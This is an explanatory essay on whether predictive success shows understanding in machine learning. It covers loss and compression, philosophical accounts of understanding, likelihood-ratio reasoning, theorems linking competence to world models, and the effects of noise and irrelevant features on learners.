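# Is predictive success in machine learning a reliable sign of understanding?

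## Prediction, understanding, and the inference from one to the other

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of these systems learn by prediction. The system is given part of an example and predicts the rest, and training adjusts it to make its next prediction slightly better. Its developers then test it on new cases. When it does well, people are tempted to conclude that it understands what it predicts, whether that is a disease, a language or the motion of a falling stone.

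Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far predictive success supports the conclusion that a model understands, and the disagreement matters in practice. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model has scored 95% on a medical diagnosis benchmark, a standard set of test questions. But a model could reach that score by relying on superficial cues. The doctor is also asking because the case is unusual, so a good record on ordinary cases is of limited help.

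### How a system learns to predict

A machine learning system might sort photographs into cats and everything else. Its input is an image, which the computer stores as a list of numbers. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, becomes a list of 784 numbers. The output is a probability that the picture shows a cat. The system computes this output using a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn 2026) writes the function as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters.

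Learning runs in a loop. The system receives an input x whose correct output y somebody already knows, and produces an output of its own. A formula, the loss, measures how bad that output was. A procedure named gradient descent then nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Over n examples, the quantity to bring down is the average

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

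The examples in this loop make up the training set. Developers hold back other examples, the test set, and score the finished system on those. They do so because a system with enough parameters could reach zero loss by storing every training example with its answer, without learning anything that applies to new cases.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same loop with text. The input is a stretch of writing, and the correct output is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" is the next token, its loss is about 0.1. If it gives only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, treat this number as a measure of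 surprise, so a good predictor is one with low surprise on most of its data. Some researchers go further and hold that low enough surprise requires understanding, because a system can only achieve it by compressing its data into the rules that produced them.

A feature is any property of an input that a system can use to make a prediction, such as an animal's whiskers, the patch of grass behind it, or the length of a sentence. The training distribution is the range of cases the training examples came from, together with how often each kind of case occurs. Noise is variation in the data that carries no information about what the system should predict. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is given later.

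When developers draw the test set from the same source as the training set, as they often do, the score gives no direct evidence of how the model will perform on different kinds of data. Freeborn recounts a demonstration by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, f(x) = x, using only even numbers. The network did well on other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense on odd numbers, a failure that a test set of even numbers would not have revealed.

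### What counts as understanding

Nobody can tell how good a sign prediction is without first settling what it is a sign of. Freeborn offers a deliberately thin account that can apply to machines as well as people. A system understands some property of a target insofar as it meets four criteria:

1. The system contains an internal model of some aspect of the target, good enough for the purpose at hand.
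2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to those of the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn gives the example of a physics student who wants to predict how many unstable barium nuclei remain in a sample. The student's model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, in which nuclei decay at a rate proportional to the number left. The bridge principles link N to the expected number of nuclei and t to the time on the laboratory clock, and a separate measurement of the half-life fixes λ. The student can then calculate N at any moment, including those nobody has measured. A student who had only copied out a table of past counts would fail the second criterion, even if the table were accurate. Each nucleus decays at random, so the smooth equation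 is an idealisation, which Freeborn allows for. Understanding of this kind also comes in degrees.

For the requirement of derivation, Freeborn counts only procedures that the working system itself runs. Suppose researchers use a tool of their own to read a correct street map out of a trained network's internal activity. This shows that the network carries the information, but not yet that it uses the map to choose a route.

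Freeborn proposes testing for memorisation by changing a situation in ways that should not affect the property being predicted, such as the lighting or background in a photograph of a cat, and checking whether the prediction holds. Formally, the system's prediction p̂ should satisfy p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω)) for every situation ω in the intended domain and every harmless change π. A system that relies on accidental features of its training set will tend to fail. Passing is necessary for non-memorisation, but Freeborn does not present it as sufficient. Somebody also has to decide which changes count as harmless.

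Understanding a domain means having an internal model that tracks its real regularities, and deriving correct answers from that model rather than from luck or memorised cases. Freeborn thinks current neural networks often have this kind of understanding, but in poorly connected fragments.

Other accounts require more. On a causal account, a model must correctly predict the effects of interventions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A system could estimate P(storm | low reading) very well and still be wrong about P(storm | do(low reading)), where "do" means that somebody has forced the reading. Some philosophers, including Henk de Regt, identify understanding a phenomenon with having an explanation of it. Queloz and Beckmann disagree. On their view, explaining is how one person passes a mental model to another, so the ability to explain is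 a symptom of understanding rather than part of its definition.

Understanding may also require a conscious grasp of the subject. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review of the competing accounts by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives the example of someone who has read that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Perhaps only a conscious being gains what the comparison adds. There is no agreed way to measure conscious experience, so if the definition of understanding includes it, no test of prediction can settle whether a machine understands. Freeborn's criteria are less demanding, and evidence can help show whether a machine meets them.

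Chen and colleagues also show why the choice of definition matters. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of real observations, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt². On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real observations. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in performance will rank LOOK-UP higher, while one who thinks performance is only evidence of something inside the program can prefer EQUATION. Freeborn's criteria also favour EQUATION. LOOK-UP cannot answer for a time that is missing from its table. Although these programs are invented, a test score can rank real systems in the wrong order too.

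### Four tests and an adding circuit

If prediction is only evidence of understanding, it makes sense to look for other evidence too. *Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) proposes four kinds of test: predicting a phenomenon, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and creating or re-creating it. Its running example is a full adder, a small electronic circuit that adds three binary inputs and gives the sum as two binary digits. The circuit is built from logic gates, such as AND gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 1, and XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one input is 1. Bieger and Thórisson added delays to some wires so that a solver must also reason about time.

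A prediction test gives a system the values of some variables at certain times and requires it to predict others. If the system must predict an output from inputs, it should answer correctly if it understands the circuit and has all the relevant inputs. If it must infer the inputs that might have caused an output, several answers may fit, and even perfect understanding cannot guarantee the right one. If it must predict one variable from another that shares a cause with it, a statistical correlation may be enough.

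In a goal-achievement task, every wire might start at 0, and the solver might have to bring the output X to 1 before time 10 while keeping another wire, Q, at 0 throughout. It controls only A and B, but it can watch C. The solver can work backwards from X. X is a delayed copy of a wire U, so U must reach 1 earlier, by the length of the delay. U is the output of an XOR gate with inputs R and S, so exactly one of them must be 1 at that moment. S is a delayed copy of C, which the solver cannot control, so it has to watch C, work out what S will be, and set A and B so that R has the opposite value. If the delay on C is short and an opponent controls C, the task may have no solution.

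Explanation calls for selection. Suppose that the output of an AND gate has just turned to 1, that input A has been 1 all along, and that input B changed a moment ago. A proper explanation picks out B. A printout of everything the system has stored would contain the answer and would not count as giving it. Re-creation is a design task, for example to build an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, out of one AND gate and three NOT gates. (Invert both inputs, feed them to the AND gate, and invert the result.)

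Bieger and Thórisson rank an evaluation that tests prediction alone as the least thorough, and hold that each further kind of test improves it. They reason that memorisation is enough for prediction in tasks that do not change, and that correlation is often enough. The adder supports their view. If its delays are ignored, it has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so a table with eight rows predicts every output perfectly. But the table contains no information about the wires between the inputs and outputs, so it does not help in keeping Q at 0.

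Still, the ranking depends on how narrow the prediction questions are. Bieger and Thórisson want a prediction test to cover all the variables and relations in the circuit, and a system that has only the eight-row table would fail questions about the inner wires just as surely as it fails the goal task. The other three tests are also open to imitation, since a system can memorise an explanation. Bieger and Thórisson claim only that a system without understanding is unlikely to pass all four. Queloz and Beckmann rate accurate prediction of novel data as the most direct evidence of a good mental model, but most test sets require much less than that.

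### The sceptical argument

The case against reading understanding off predictive success goes as follows.

1. Training lowers the loss on examples from the training distribution. Any feature that lowers it will serve, whether or not it bears on what people want the system to grasp.
2. A system can therefore predict well on the strength of features that do not matter.
3. A system can also predict badly because of noise in the data or the complexity of the question, even where its grasp of the subject is sound.
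4. General intelligence needs integrated knowledge: a few connected principles that serve many tasks, as opposed to separate rules for separate cases.
5. So success at prediction may not show that a system has the kind of knowledge that general intelligence needs.

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an essay on an internet forum, illustrates the opening premise with a model that learns to predict the next move across all recorded chess games. The model would learn to play well, but it would also learn to play badly in the manner of every weak player on record, and that the King's Indian Defence, an opening, was more likely in the 1960s than in the 1990s. All of this lowers the loss, but very little of it helps the model win. The essay also forecasts that models trained this way would keep failing at novel, difficult problems. That forecast is now out of date, but the observation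 about loss does not depend on it.

Queloz and Beckmann report a real case that supports the second premise. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, which it did reliably. They examined its inner workings and found that it was using actors' names, which happened to correlate with the verdicts in the data. Replacing a name with that of an actor associated with the opposite verdict often flipped the classification.

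Failure can also mislead, though this is easier to overlook. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Rai and colleagues on language models that made mistakes in balancing parentheses. The models contained reliable mechanisms for the task, but unreliable ones swamped them, and amplifying the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The cause was interference inside the model, not noise or a complicated question, so the case supports only the general form of the third premise, that a wrong answer does not establish that the competence is missing. Thórisson and Kremelberg likewise say in *Do Machines Understand?* that an inability to do a task can have many causes unrelated to understanding.

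The fourth premise is the least secure. Bieger and Thórisson argue that a system with no grasp of what made its knowledge true in old situations has no systematic way to adapt that knowledge to new ones. This is plausible but has not been shown empirically, and a system with enough separate rules might cope with many new situations.

The conclusion is easy to accept because of the word "may". Few people would deny that a system could predict well and understand little. The disagreement is over how often that happens and on which tests, and settling it requires a measure of understanding.

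### When success is a reliable sign

Medicine has a suitable one. A test that comes back positive for nearly every sick patient is worthless if it also comes back positive for nearly every healthy one. What matters is how much likelier the result is in the one group than in the other, and doctors express this as a likelihood ratio. For understanding, the ratio is

LR = P(success | understanding) / P(success | no understanding).

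At a ratio of 1, success is no evidence of understanding. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more reliable a sign success is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system understands after it passes a test are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio. The sceptical premises describe two ways the ratio can fall. Features that do not matter raise the denominator, because they let systems succeed without understanding. Noise and complexity lower the numerator, because they can make a system fail even if it understands.

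Thórisson and Kremelberg reject two ways of reasoning about machines. Some people hold that a machine which does a task must understand it. In effect, they set P(success | no understanding) to zero, so a single success is enough to prove understanding. Others assume that machines cannot understand, and infer from each success that the task never required understanding. Because they start with zero odds that the machine understands, no likelihood ratio can raise those odds. *An Essay concerning machine understanding (2024)* finds something like the first way of reasoning in reports of "emergent" mental abilities in AI, where investigators see a system solve a problem that supposedly depends on some cognitive process and take its success as a sign of that process.

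To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 200 systems understand a subject. All 200 take an ordinary benchmark whose questions resemble the training examples, and 95% of the systems that understand the subject pass, as do 80% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Of the 175 systems that pass, 95 understand the subject, so a pass raises the probability that a system understands it only from 0.50 to 0.54.

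Now suppose the systems that passed the benchmark take a follow-up test, independent of the benchmark, on which the usual shortcuts do not work. The pass rate is 90% for systems that understand and 20% for those that do not, a ratio of 4.5. Passing raises the odds of understanding to 1.19 × 4.5, or about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 0.84. Nearly all of the gain comes from the follow-up, which would have raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.82 without the benchmark. Nine independent passes on tests like the benchmark would be needed to provide as much evidence as one pass on the follow-up.

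A failure has a different likelihood ratio from a pass. On the benchmark, 5% of the systems that understand fail, compared with 20% of the others, so a failure lowers the probability that a system understands from 0.50 to 0.20. A pass can thus be nearly uninformative even when a failure is fairly informative. But this holds only while systems that understand seldom fail. If noisier or more complicated questions cut the pass rates to 60% and 50%, a pass gives a probability of 0.55, much as before, and a failure gives 0.44, so neither result is very informative.

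We can multiply the ratios only if passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the other, both among systems that understand and among those that don't. If one shortcut works on both tests, the 80 systems that passed the benchmark without understanding will pass the follow-up more than 20% of the time, and 0.84 is too high. A new benchmark drawn from the same kind of material therefore adds less evidence than an independent test would.

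Real rates are hard to estimate because nobody has a set of systems already sorted into those that understand and those that do not. For people, long experience partly makes up for this. Few people do well on the American bar exam without a fair grasp of law, so for people P(success | no understanding) is low. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters (2025)* applies the idea to benchmarks for language models, which are often meant to measure something as abstract as "reasoning".

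Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could score within the top 10% on that exam. But the human rate does not automatically apply to GPT-4. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways that people do. Examiners can pick a few questions that trip up a confused student because they know how students get confused. A model confused in a way that no student has been could answer all of those questions correctly.

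## Why good prediction may require understanding

There is an argument that machines, too, seldom succeed without understanding. Perhaps the only feasible way to predict well enough, over a wide enough range of cases, is to learn the rules that produced those cases. This argument starts from a link between prediction and compression, and it doesn't rely on comparing machines with people.

### Prediction as compression

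Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few binary digits, or bits, as possible. Before each token, both copies assign the same probabilities to what might come next. The two parties can therefore agree on a code in which likely tokens are short and unlikely ones are long. In the best such code, a token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs three. (A technique named arithmetic coding deals with fractions of a bit by encoding the whole text as a single number.)

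This is the training loss in different units. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, encoding the word takes 0.15 bits, and at 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits. These are the earlier losses of 0.1 and 4.6, divided by ln 2. So a model with a lower loss on a text also gives a shorter description of it.

The receiver needs the model as well as the message, so a fair count includes both:

L(H) + L(D | H).

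Here L(H) is the length of the hypothesis (the rule or model), and L(D | H) is the length of the data once the receiver has the hypothesis. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen made minimizing the sum of the two a general method for choosing models, called the minimum description length principle.

There are 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose the receiver knows the pairs and needs only their sums. Each sum is one of the 199 numbers from 0 to 198, so it takes log₂ 199, or about 7.6 bits, and the full table takes about 76,400 bits. A rule for addition is far shorter. The table for a full adder has eight rows with two output digits each, which makes 16 bits, and a chain of seven adders, each passing its carry to the next, can add any two numbers up to 127. Even if the instructions for building the chain bring the total to 500 bits, the rule is about 150 times shorter than the table of sums.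 The rule makes no mistakes, so L(D | H) is zero.

The more of the rule a predictor captures, the fewer bits it needs per answer. A predictor that uses only how often each sum occurs (99 comes from 100 different pairs, 0 from just one) needs about 7.4 bits. One that can add the tens digits but uses only how often each sum of units occurs needs about 4.0, and one that uses the whole rule needs none. Even if 100 of the answers were misprints, the sender could add a list of corrections at about 21 bits each, bringing the total to only 2,600 bits.

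This argument has a gap, because ordinary training lowers only L(D | H). The loss doesn't include the network's size, so a large enough network could store the table. We can close the gap by counting the loss on each example before the system trains on it. The receiver can then repeat the same training step by step, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the parameters. By this count, a system that only stores sums needs 7.6 bits for every new pair throughout training. A system that discovers addition after 500 pairs needs about 3,800 bits up to that point and almost none afterwards. Similarly, when a language model reads most of its training text only once, storing one passage does little to lower its loss on the next.

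### From short rules to new cases

A short description of old data is useful for prediction only if it also works on new data. Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved a connection. They showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations is also an efficient method of learning to predict. The bound behind the result is simple. If a rule of b bits fits all m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new cases is at most

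(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Kearns and Vazirani give a short proof in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. A rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are only 2^b rules of b bits, so the chance that at least one bad rule fits all m examples is at most 2^b · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

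For a 500-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.01, the bound is (346.6 + 4.6)/10,000, or about 3.5%. For the 76,400-bit table, the same formula gives more than 500%, which guarantees nothing. A guarantee would be unwarranted, because if the 10,000 examples are drawn at random from the 10,000 pairs, they will include only about 63% of the pairs, and a system that had stored them would have no answer for the rest.

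The bound depends heavily on the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. An error rate of 3.5% allows a rule that is wrong whenever both numbers are above 81, since only 324 of the 10,000 pairs meet that condition. If a later user needs only sums of numbers above 81, the rule will be wrong every time. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) also point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that the setting is constrained, with noiseless samples.

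The statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a different objection in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). Shalizi accepts the theorem but denies that its guarantee depends on the rules being simple. Short rules get a good bound because there are few of them. A small set of very long, convoluted rules would give an equally good guarantee, provided the set was fixed in advance and one of its rules fitted the data. Shalizi adds that a model known to be false can predict better than the true one, for instance when there are too few data to fit the true model properly. The bound therefore gives good protection against coincidence but much weaker support for the idea that a successful rule describes how the data came about, which understanding seems to require.

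### The argument applied to language models

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument for language models in 2023. In a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, he imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that a system has to understand the story to predict that word well. The argument is meant to apply to text in general. What people write reflects the world and their own thoughts and motives, so a system that keeps improving its predictions of text must capture more and more of these.

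How convincing Sutskever's argument is depends on how good the prediction is. If a system can only guess among ten equally likely suspects, its loss on the culprit's name is 3.3 bits. A system that has learned the genre's habits, such as making the culprit seem harmless in the early chapters, might narrow the suspects to two and reduce the loss to one bit without following any of the alibis. To get close to zero across many novels, it would need to use the clues. The argument is therefore strongest for predictions that are better than surface patterns alone could produce, and it is hard to know in advance how good those patterns can get.

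Some critics reject this argument because they think a system that only predicts the next token is not the kind of thing that can understand. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, replies that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander also draws on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. On this view, a child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The child ends up doing arithmetic, which nobody would describe as merely predicting the teacher.

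Alexander's most concrete evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, who examined how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks in text. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. So the training task produced a mechanism that counts and compares lengths. This is good evidence against the claim that predictors can contain only word statistics, but neither it nor Alexander's analogy with the brain shows that every successful predictor contains such a mechanism.

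*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) tries to supply a more general link. Its model of text assumes that hidden concepts c generate the words, and that the context x bears on the next token y only through those concepts. In that case

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the possible concepts. A system that matches the left-hand side has matched something built out of p(c | x), the probabilities of the concepts given the context, and the paper derives an equation between these probabilities and the representations that the system learns. But it starts from the assumption that the text has this tidy structure.

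### What success under many shifts requires

Two more theorems assume nothing about how a system works inside. They start from what the system can do and derive what it must have learned.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a score. The decision doesn't affect the environment, so the paper's theorem applies to ordinary prediction tasks such as classification. The environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which the agent may be unable to see. The best decision has to depend on how these variables are distributed, since otherwise one fixed answer would always be best.

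The demanding assumption is that the agent copes with distribution shift without retraining. It must do nearly as well as possible after every local intervention and every random mixture of them, knowing which interventions have taken place. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing it or adding 2 to it.

If an agent always makes the best decision, an observer who knows the scoring rule can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the score, along with their probabilities. The observer needs only the agent's decisions under the various shifts. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those that depend on finely tuned numbers. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the reconstruction has errors roughly in proportion to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.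 Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under all these shifts.

A simplified barometer case shows why the reconstruction works. An agent scores a point for correctly predicting storm or no storm. It cannot see the sky or the dial, but it knows which interventions may occur and with what probability. If somebody forces the needle down, the chance of a storm is 0.2, so the agent predicts no storm. Suppose a second intervention makes a storm certain, and that the first occurs with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The overall chance of a storm is then 0.2q + (1 − q). This equals one half at q = 0.625, so the best prediction switches from storm to no storm as q rises past that point. An observer who sees the agent switch there can work backwards to the 0.2. If forcing the needle up gives the same switching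 point, the observer can conclude that the needle has no effect on storms. The agent could not have switched at the right point for every such mixture unless its decisions encoded these facts.

### What success at many goals requires

The barometer agent makes only one decision. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study what an agent must know to achieve many different goals when its actions change its surroundings.

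The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state can lead to every other by some series of actions, and the probabilities never change. A goal may require up to n steps in a given order, or offer a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

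√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A full set of these estimates is a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and how it changes. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate from an agent that can handle 101-step goals is within 0.075 of the true probability. For 10,001-step goals, it is within 0.0075.

The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent robot chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. The best point to switch is r = 30, the median number of openings. An observer who checks the robot's first action at each value of r can therefore work out the 30% without seeing anyone push the door. If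 the robot is competent but not perfect, it may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

The argument requires goals of more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perfectly achieve goals it must reach with its next action and still reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes, because it only has to know which action is best. This doesn't carry over directly to language models, since their loss rewards accurate probabilities and not just the best guess, but it does apply to a benchmark that scores only the top answer.

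The assumptions are strong, but later work has relaxed several of them. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, every agent failed completely at some goals in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The reconstructed model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can see only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average over a family of tests, not on every goal. It shows that in partly hidden environments, such an agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different predictions on the tests.

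These results are the best support for inferring understanding from success. If success means near-optimal performance across all the goals or shifts in question, they push the P(success | no understanding) term of the likelihood ratio towards zero. But Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy, the complete pattern of its choices, contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Freeborn's requirement of derivation may therefore still be unmet.

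### Where the case stops

The mathematics of compression concerns total or average loss, which errors on rare cases may barely change. In a novel of 100,000 words, solving the murder saves at most 3.3 bits on the name, or 0.00003 bits per word. Training rewards this saving, but a system could miss it with no visible effect on its score. World models recovered from agents can also be wrong about rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound for 101-step goals with δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the transition's probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent need not learn such transitions at all. Yet rare cases often matter most, as they did for the doctor with the puzzling patient.

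Sutskever's argument is also strongest in the limit, where a system with unlimited data and the lowest possible loss would have to match the true probabilities in every context that occurs. Real training uses a finite amount of data, which many rules fit about equally well, and the shortest of them may not be the one people had in mind. A shortcut also compresses the data, as long as it holds. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that a system that predicts one step at a time may drop any fact about the past that does not change the probabilities of the next token.

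The theorems about agents avoid these problems only by assuming much more than a good test score. They apply to systems that succeed across a large set of goals or shifts, and their conclusions are limited to that set. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. A predictor that scores well on one distribution has not shown success across either many goals or many shifts. Richens and Everitt point out that even knowing exactly how often two variables occur together does not in general settle which causes the other. Language models are somewhat better placed here than a weather model trained only on past barometer readings and storms, because their training text includes reports of experiments, in which people intervened and wrote down what happened.

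## Noise and irrelevant features in the training data

The guarantee for short rules assumes that every training example comes with the right answer. Real data usually contain errors, because instruments drift and people mislabel photographs. Many inputs also have nothing to do with the answer. With such data, a system can score poorly even though it has found the right rule, or score well while storing thousands of errors.

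### Error that no learner can remove

Suppose somebody rolls two dice, shows a system the first one, and asks for the sum. The best guess is the number on the first die plus 3.5, the average roll of the second. The squared error of this guess averages 35/12, or about 2.9, and no amount of training will lower it. Statisticians call this the irreducible error, though it falls to zero if the system sees both dice.

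A system that learns from finite data also makes errors of its own, because it has to estimate the rule. For squared error, the two parts simply add up:

expected error = σ² + extra error,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. In most real tasks nobody knows σ², so it is hard to tell how much of a disappointing score is the learner's fault. The same problem affects tests with right and wrong answers. If 10% of the answers in the test key are wrong, a system that knows every correct answer will score 90%, and a pass mark of 95% will fail it.

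### The price of 140 irrelevant features

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features. Its standard method, least squares, picks the weights that give the smallest squared error on the n training examples. If the features are independent and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and n is greater than d + 1, the expected extra error is exactly

σ²d / (n − d − 1).

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof. Least squares fits a little of the noise along with the signal, so every weight comes out slightly wrong. When each feature has a variance of 1, the squared error averages σ²/(n − d − 1) per weight, or dσ²/(n − d − 1) across all d weights.

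With 200 examples, σ² = 1 and ten relevant features, the extra error is 10/189, or about 0.05. Adding 140 irrelevant features raises it to 150/49, or about 3.06, although the true rule hasn't changed. To get back to 0.05 with all 150 features, the learner would need nearly 3,000 examples.

An extra error of 3.06 can make a useful model look worthless. Suppose the ten relevant features have equal weights and together contribute a variance of 3 to the answer. A system that ignores its input and always predicts the average has an error of 3 + 1 = 4. The regression with 150 features does slightly worse, with an error of 4.06, yet most of the rule can be recovered from its weights. The true weight is about 0.55 for each relevant feature and 0 for each irrelevant one, and the estimates are typically off by only 0.14. Keeping only the features with estimated weights above 0.35 in absolute value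 would, on average, retain about nine of the ten relevant features and only about two of the 140 others. Refitting the model with those features on 200 new examples would reduce the error to about 1.3.

If anything, the formula understates the error. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that Gaussian features are almost the easiest case. In simulations, Sudjianto and Burakov found that the error was higher than the formula predicts when examples were few and extreme values were more common than among Gaussian features.

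Random noise averages out as the data grow, but systematic errors do not. Sudjianto and Burakov consider a student model that learns from the outputs of a biased teacher model. More data brings the student closer to the teacher, but the teacher's bias still sets a minimum for the student's error. If the teacher also supplied the test answers, the student could get an excellent score and still have the bias.

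### Learners that cope with irrelevant features

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to select some rules over others that also fit the data. Least squares is not biased toward rules that use few features. Some other learners are, and this bias can make irrelevant features much less harmful.

An early example is the Winnow algorithm, which Littlestone (1988) introduced in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. In its basic version, each of d features is either on or off, and the right answer is "yes" whenever at least one of k relevant features is on. Winnow starts without information about which features are relevant, so it gives every feature a weight of 1. For each example, it adds up the weights of the features that are on and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds d/2. It changes the weights only after a mistake. If it wrongly predicted "no", it doubles the weights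 of the features that were on, and if it wrongly predicted "yes", it sets those weights to zero.

Littlestone proved that Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ d + 2 mistakes, whatever the order of the examples. A relevant feature never loses weight, because the right answer is "yes" whenever it is on. Each wrong "no" doubles the weight of at least one relevant feature, and no weight can grow beyond d, so there are at most k log₂ d wrong "no" answers. Each wrong "yes" removes at least d/2 from the total weight. That total starts at d and gains at most d/2 from each wrong "no", so wrong "yes" answers can outnumber wrong "no" answers by at most two.

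With five relevant features, the limit on Winnow's mistakes is 101 when there are 1,000 features in total and 201 when there are a million. Littlestone contrasts this with the perceptron, an older algorithm that adjusts weights by adding and subtracting. In experiments by Hampson and Volper, the perceptron's mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Winnow's limit assumes that the learner is always given the right answer after a mistake, so it doesn't cover noise.

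*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) reports a similar contrast between two versions of logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. To discourage the model from fitting noise, developers often add a penalty for large weights, which is called regularisation. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. A weight of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the L1 penalty but only 0.0001 to the L2 penalty, so reducing a small weight to exactly zero barely lowers the L2 penalty. L1 typically sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model.

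Ng proved that with L1, the number of examples needed to learn well grows only as the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With L2, in the worst case, it grows at least in proportion to that number. This is because L2 treats all directions in the space of inputs alike. Rotating the whole space, which replaces the original features with mixtures of them, would not change the learner's predictions, so the learner cannot favour rules that use a single original feature over rules that use a mixture of all of them. Ng's worst-case result also covers standard neural networks that start from symmetrically random weights, though the worst case need not be typical.

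One of Ng's experiments used 100 training examples and a single relevant feature. As the total number of features rose to 1,000, the error with L1 regularization stayed very low, while the error with L2 regularization quickly approached 50%, no better than chance. Both learners had the same data and could express the same simple rule, so the L2 learner's failure didn't show that the data lacked a pattern. The guarantee for L1 applies only when a few features are enough to predict well.

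### Memorising random labels

A system may also fit noise without any sign of trouble in training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, first with the true labels and then with every training label replaced by a random one. One network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times, but its accuracy on the test images fell from about 86% with the true labels to 9.8% with the random ones, which is what guessing would give.

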